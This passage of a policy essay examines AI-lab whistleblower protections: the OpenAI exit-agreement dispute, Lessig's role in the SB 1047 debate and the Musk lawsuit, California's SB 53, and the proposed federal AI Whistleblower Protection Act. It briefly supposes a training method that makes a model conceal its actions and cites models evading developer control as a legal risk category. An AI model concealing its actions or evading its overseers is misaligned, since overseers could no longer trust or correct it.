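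In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Newton called the India claim Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. He acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the group's charges felt so thin. There might also have been little more to tell, and the public could not tell which explanation was correct.

Trade secrets are the hardest case. Suppose a researcher discovers that a new training method makes a model conceal what it is doing, and she can't explain the danger without describing the method. The open-discussion principle would not let her publish the method, but the anonymous-reporting principle would let her take it to a regulator or an independent organisation with a duty to keep it secret. Saunders suggested that such an organisation could then announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns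 and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

If no such process existed, or if it failed, the last-resort principle would let her publish the method. Achiam's objection is strongest here, because other developers could copy the method along with its dangers. OpenAI's policy, which it published in October 2024, protects reports to government agencies but, according to Bloomberg Tax, does not extend to revealing trade secrets. It is therefore unclear what she could tell an agency if the trade secret were itself the danger. Mowshowitz saw the lack of a safe place to take such information as a strong reason to create a regulator that could receive it in confidence.

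## How Lessig used the episode in the SB 1047 debate and in court, and what the law now protects

In August 2024, Lessig defended California's SB 1047 in The Nation. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models, initially those costing at least $100 million to train, to write and follow safety protocols. Most companies building such models would have said they already had these protocols. Lessig argued that without a law, safety was something they "can promise but that they have no effective obligation to deliver".

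Two parts of the bill would have made the promises binding. Outside auditors would eventually have reviewed the protocols, and from the start the bill would have protected employees who showed that their company was not following them. This would have closed part of the gap in whistleblower protection, because skipping a test required by the company's own protocol would have been illegal, and an employee could have reported it safely.

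Lessig wrote that whistleblowers had already revealed companies breaking their own protocols. He did not name the whistleblowers or the companies, or mention OpenAI's exit agreement, so his article draws on the episode only indirectly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025 Lessig asked a judge to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He was representing twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Hilton and Krueger. The brief was mainly about who should control OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded. Reuters reported in *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) that the company's leaders wanted to give investors control, and that the former employees supported Musk's attempt to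 preserve its nonprofit status.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, brought up the exit agreement in a three-page declaration. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quotes him calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about what he knew about the non-disparagement practice and his part in it. Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things, including his commitment to OpenAI's charter.

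Markov's accusation goes further than Vox's documents, which could not show what Altman knew. The passages Goldman quotes contain no new document that proves the accusation.

OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its for-profit arm was becoming a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. Markov worked at Anthropic, so he was accusing the head of a competitor. But he also told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, which makes his declaration hard to explain as self-interest.

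Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her explanation that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, which test whether a claim is legally adequate, not whether the alleged facts are true, so her refusal is not evidence for or against what Markov said.

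In January 2026 she sent the case to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict did not settle what Altman knew about the exit agreement, because Musk's case was about OpenAI's nonprofit commitments.

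### What SB 53 protects

A year after the veto, California passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds in January 2026, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the research institute LawAI.

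SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, so an employee who reports that the company has ignored its framework is reporting a breach of law. Lessig had wanted SB 1047 to work the same way. But legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 before it passed, as the San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Enforcement therefore depends more on employees than it would have under SB 1047.

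Any employee can report a breach of SB 53, including a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, but only a "covered employee" can report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks the definition could cover only part of the safety team, or a large share of a company's staff, including anyone who works on information security. The courts may have to decide. Contractors are probably excluded, although AI companies often use them to test models.

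**Which dangers count.** The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
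- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

An enormous cyberattack would not count if a person directed the model to carry it out. LawAI also points out that employees can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of risk might kill, and that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

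Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, in Tech Policy Press, incorrectly describes it as protecting employees who "warn the public".

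Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, an employee who successfully sues a company for retaliation can recover lawyers' fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether its conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up.

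The burden of proof matters because companies usually give another reason for firing someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. SB 53 could have forced OpenAI to prove its explanation, but only if her concerns involved a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Child-safety concerns alone probably would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

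LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, a tiny fraction of the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose. A company has more reason to fear a lawsuit from the employee, in which a court can award damages.

### Company reporting channels

OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and, from October 2024, a published whistleblowing policy. SB 53 makes some of this compulsory, requiring large developers to provide a "reasonable" process for covered employees to report anonymously. These developers must send the employee who made the report monthly updates. They must also share reports with officers and directors each quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. Every developer the law covers must tell covered employees about their rights.

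This meets only part of the Right to Warn letter's request for anonymous reporting, because the required process is internal. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not define "reasonable", so a company might have its own lawyers run the process, and their duty is to the company, not the employee. The law also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who reported, which may not be difficult if only a few people are allowed to use the process.

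### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

OpenAI's promise not to enforce its non-disparagement clauses bound only OpenAI, and Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that other AI companies could still write similar agreements. They say the controversy over the exit paperwork helped convince legislators that a new law was needed, and that this led to the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

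The bill is broader than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and requires only a reasonable belief. Whistleblowers could go to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act.

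Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If there was no final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful whistleblower would get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the dispute into arbitration first.

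The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, as Cooper and Burke (2026) explain in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The two chambers were still reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The whistleblower protections were therefore still a proposal.

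The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections but would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If the freeze applied to SB 53's employee protections, California employees could lose some state rights while gaining federal ones.

### Kokotajlo's case under the two texts

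Suppose someone in Kokotajlo's position left OpenAI today, refused to sign an exit agreement like the one from 2024, and criticised a lawful practice in a newspaper.

| Feature of the case | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Has left the company | Unclear, because the definition mentions only "an employee" | Covered |
| Speaks to the press | Not covered | Not covered |
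| Criticises a lawful practice | Covered only for a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk | Covered if the company mishandled a substantial and specific danger |
| Could lose vested equity | Unclear, because the law bans retaliation without mentioning equity | Unclear, because the bill bans discrimination after employment without mentioning equity |

Neither text would protect this person for speaking to the press. Going to the attorney general instead would help, but perhaps not much. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms, and a court might see Kokotajlo's general worry about OpenAI's future conduct as one of these. A specific allegation would have a better chance of protection. If OpenAI promised a safety review in its published framework and then skipped it, any current employee could report that to the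 state as a breach of SB 53.

The federal bill also might not protect someone who had only refused to sign. It forbids retaliation for making a report or helping an investigation, but OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity because he would not sign, not because he had reported anything. Sayidali and colleagues argue more broadly that the federal proposals help people who have already come forward, but not those still deciding whether to risk a lawsuit. They cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The report found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are.

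SB 53 is stronger here because it forbids a developer to adopt or enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. OpenAI's 2024 non-disparagement clause would probably violate that rule if it contained no exception for reports to the authorities. But OpenAI could add that exception and still forbid the employee to criticise it in a newspaper.

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy an SEC rule under which imposing a silencing agreement is itself a violation, even if it silences nobody. The SEC has obtained an $18 million penalty in one such case. Sayidali and colleagues also want the law to state that an equity clawback counts as retaliation. Otherwise, a court might decide that equity in a private company is too speculative to value, a difficulty Lessig's wage argument also faces. In California, someone threatened with a clawback for refusing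 to sign would still have to rely mainly on wage law or contract law, neither of which depends on whom the employee has spoken to.

### Trade secrets and the exclusion of the press

Bullock and Arnold acknowledge a serious objection to such whistleblower laws, which is that overly broad protection could let a disgruntled employee give a company's technical secrets to a competitor and claim to be warning the public. They reply that the federal bill protects only reports to government officials or within the company. This is a good answer on trade secrets, since a regulator is not building a rival model. But the restriction also excludes disclosures to the press that contain no trade secrets, such as Kokotajlo's allegation about Microsoft's tests in India.

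Neither text lists independent evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report, so Tomek Korbak would have had difficulty relying on either to protect his communications with METR.

Officials may also be unable to act on employees' reports. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could therefore report a grave but lawful danger and keep her job without any official acting on the report.

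AIWI proposes amending the federal bill to protect public disclosure when reporting through other channels has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This resembles the Right to Warn letter's last-resort principle. The amendment would have protected Kokotajlo's newspaper interviews only if he could show that one of those conditions applied.
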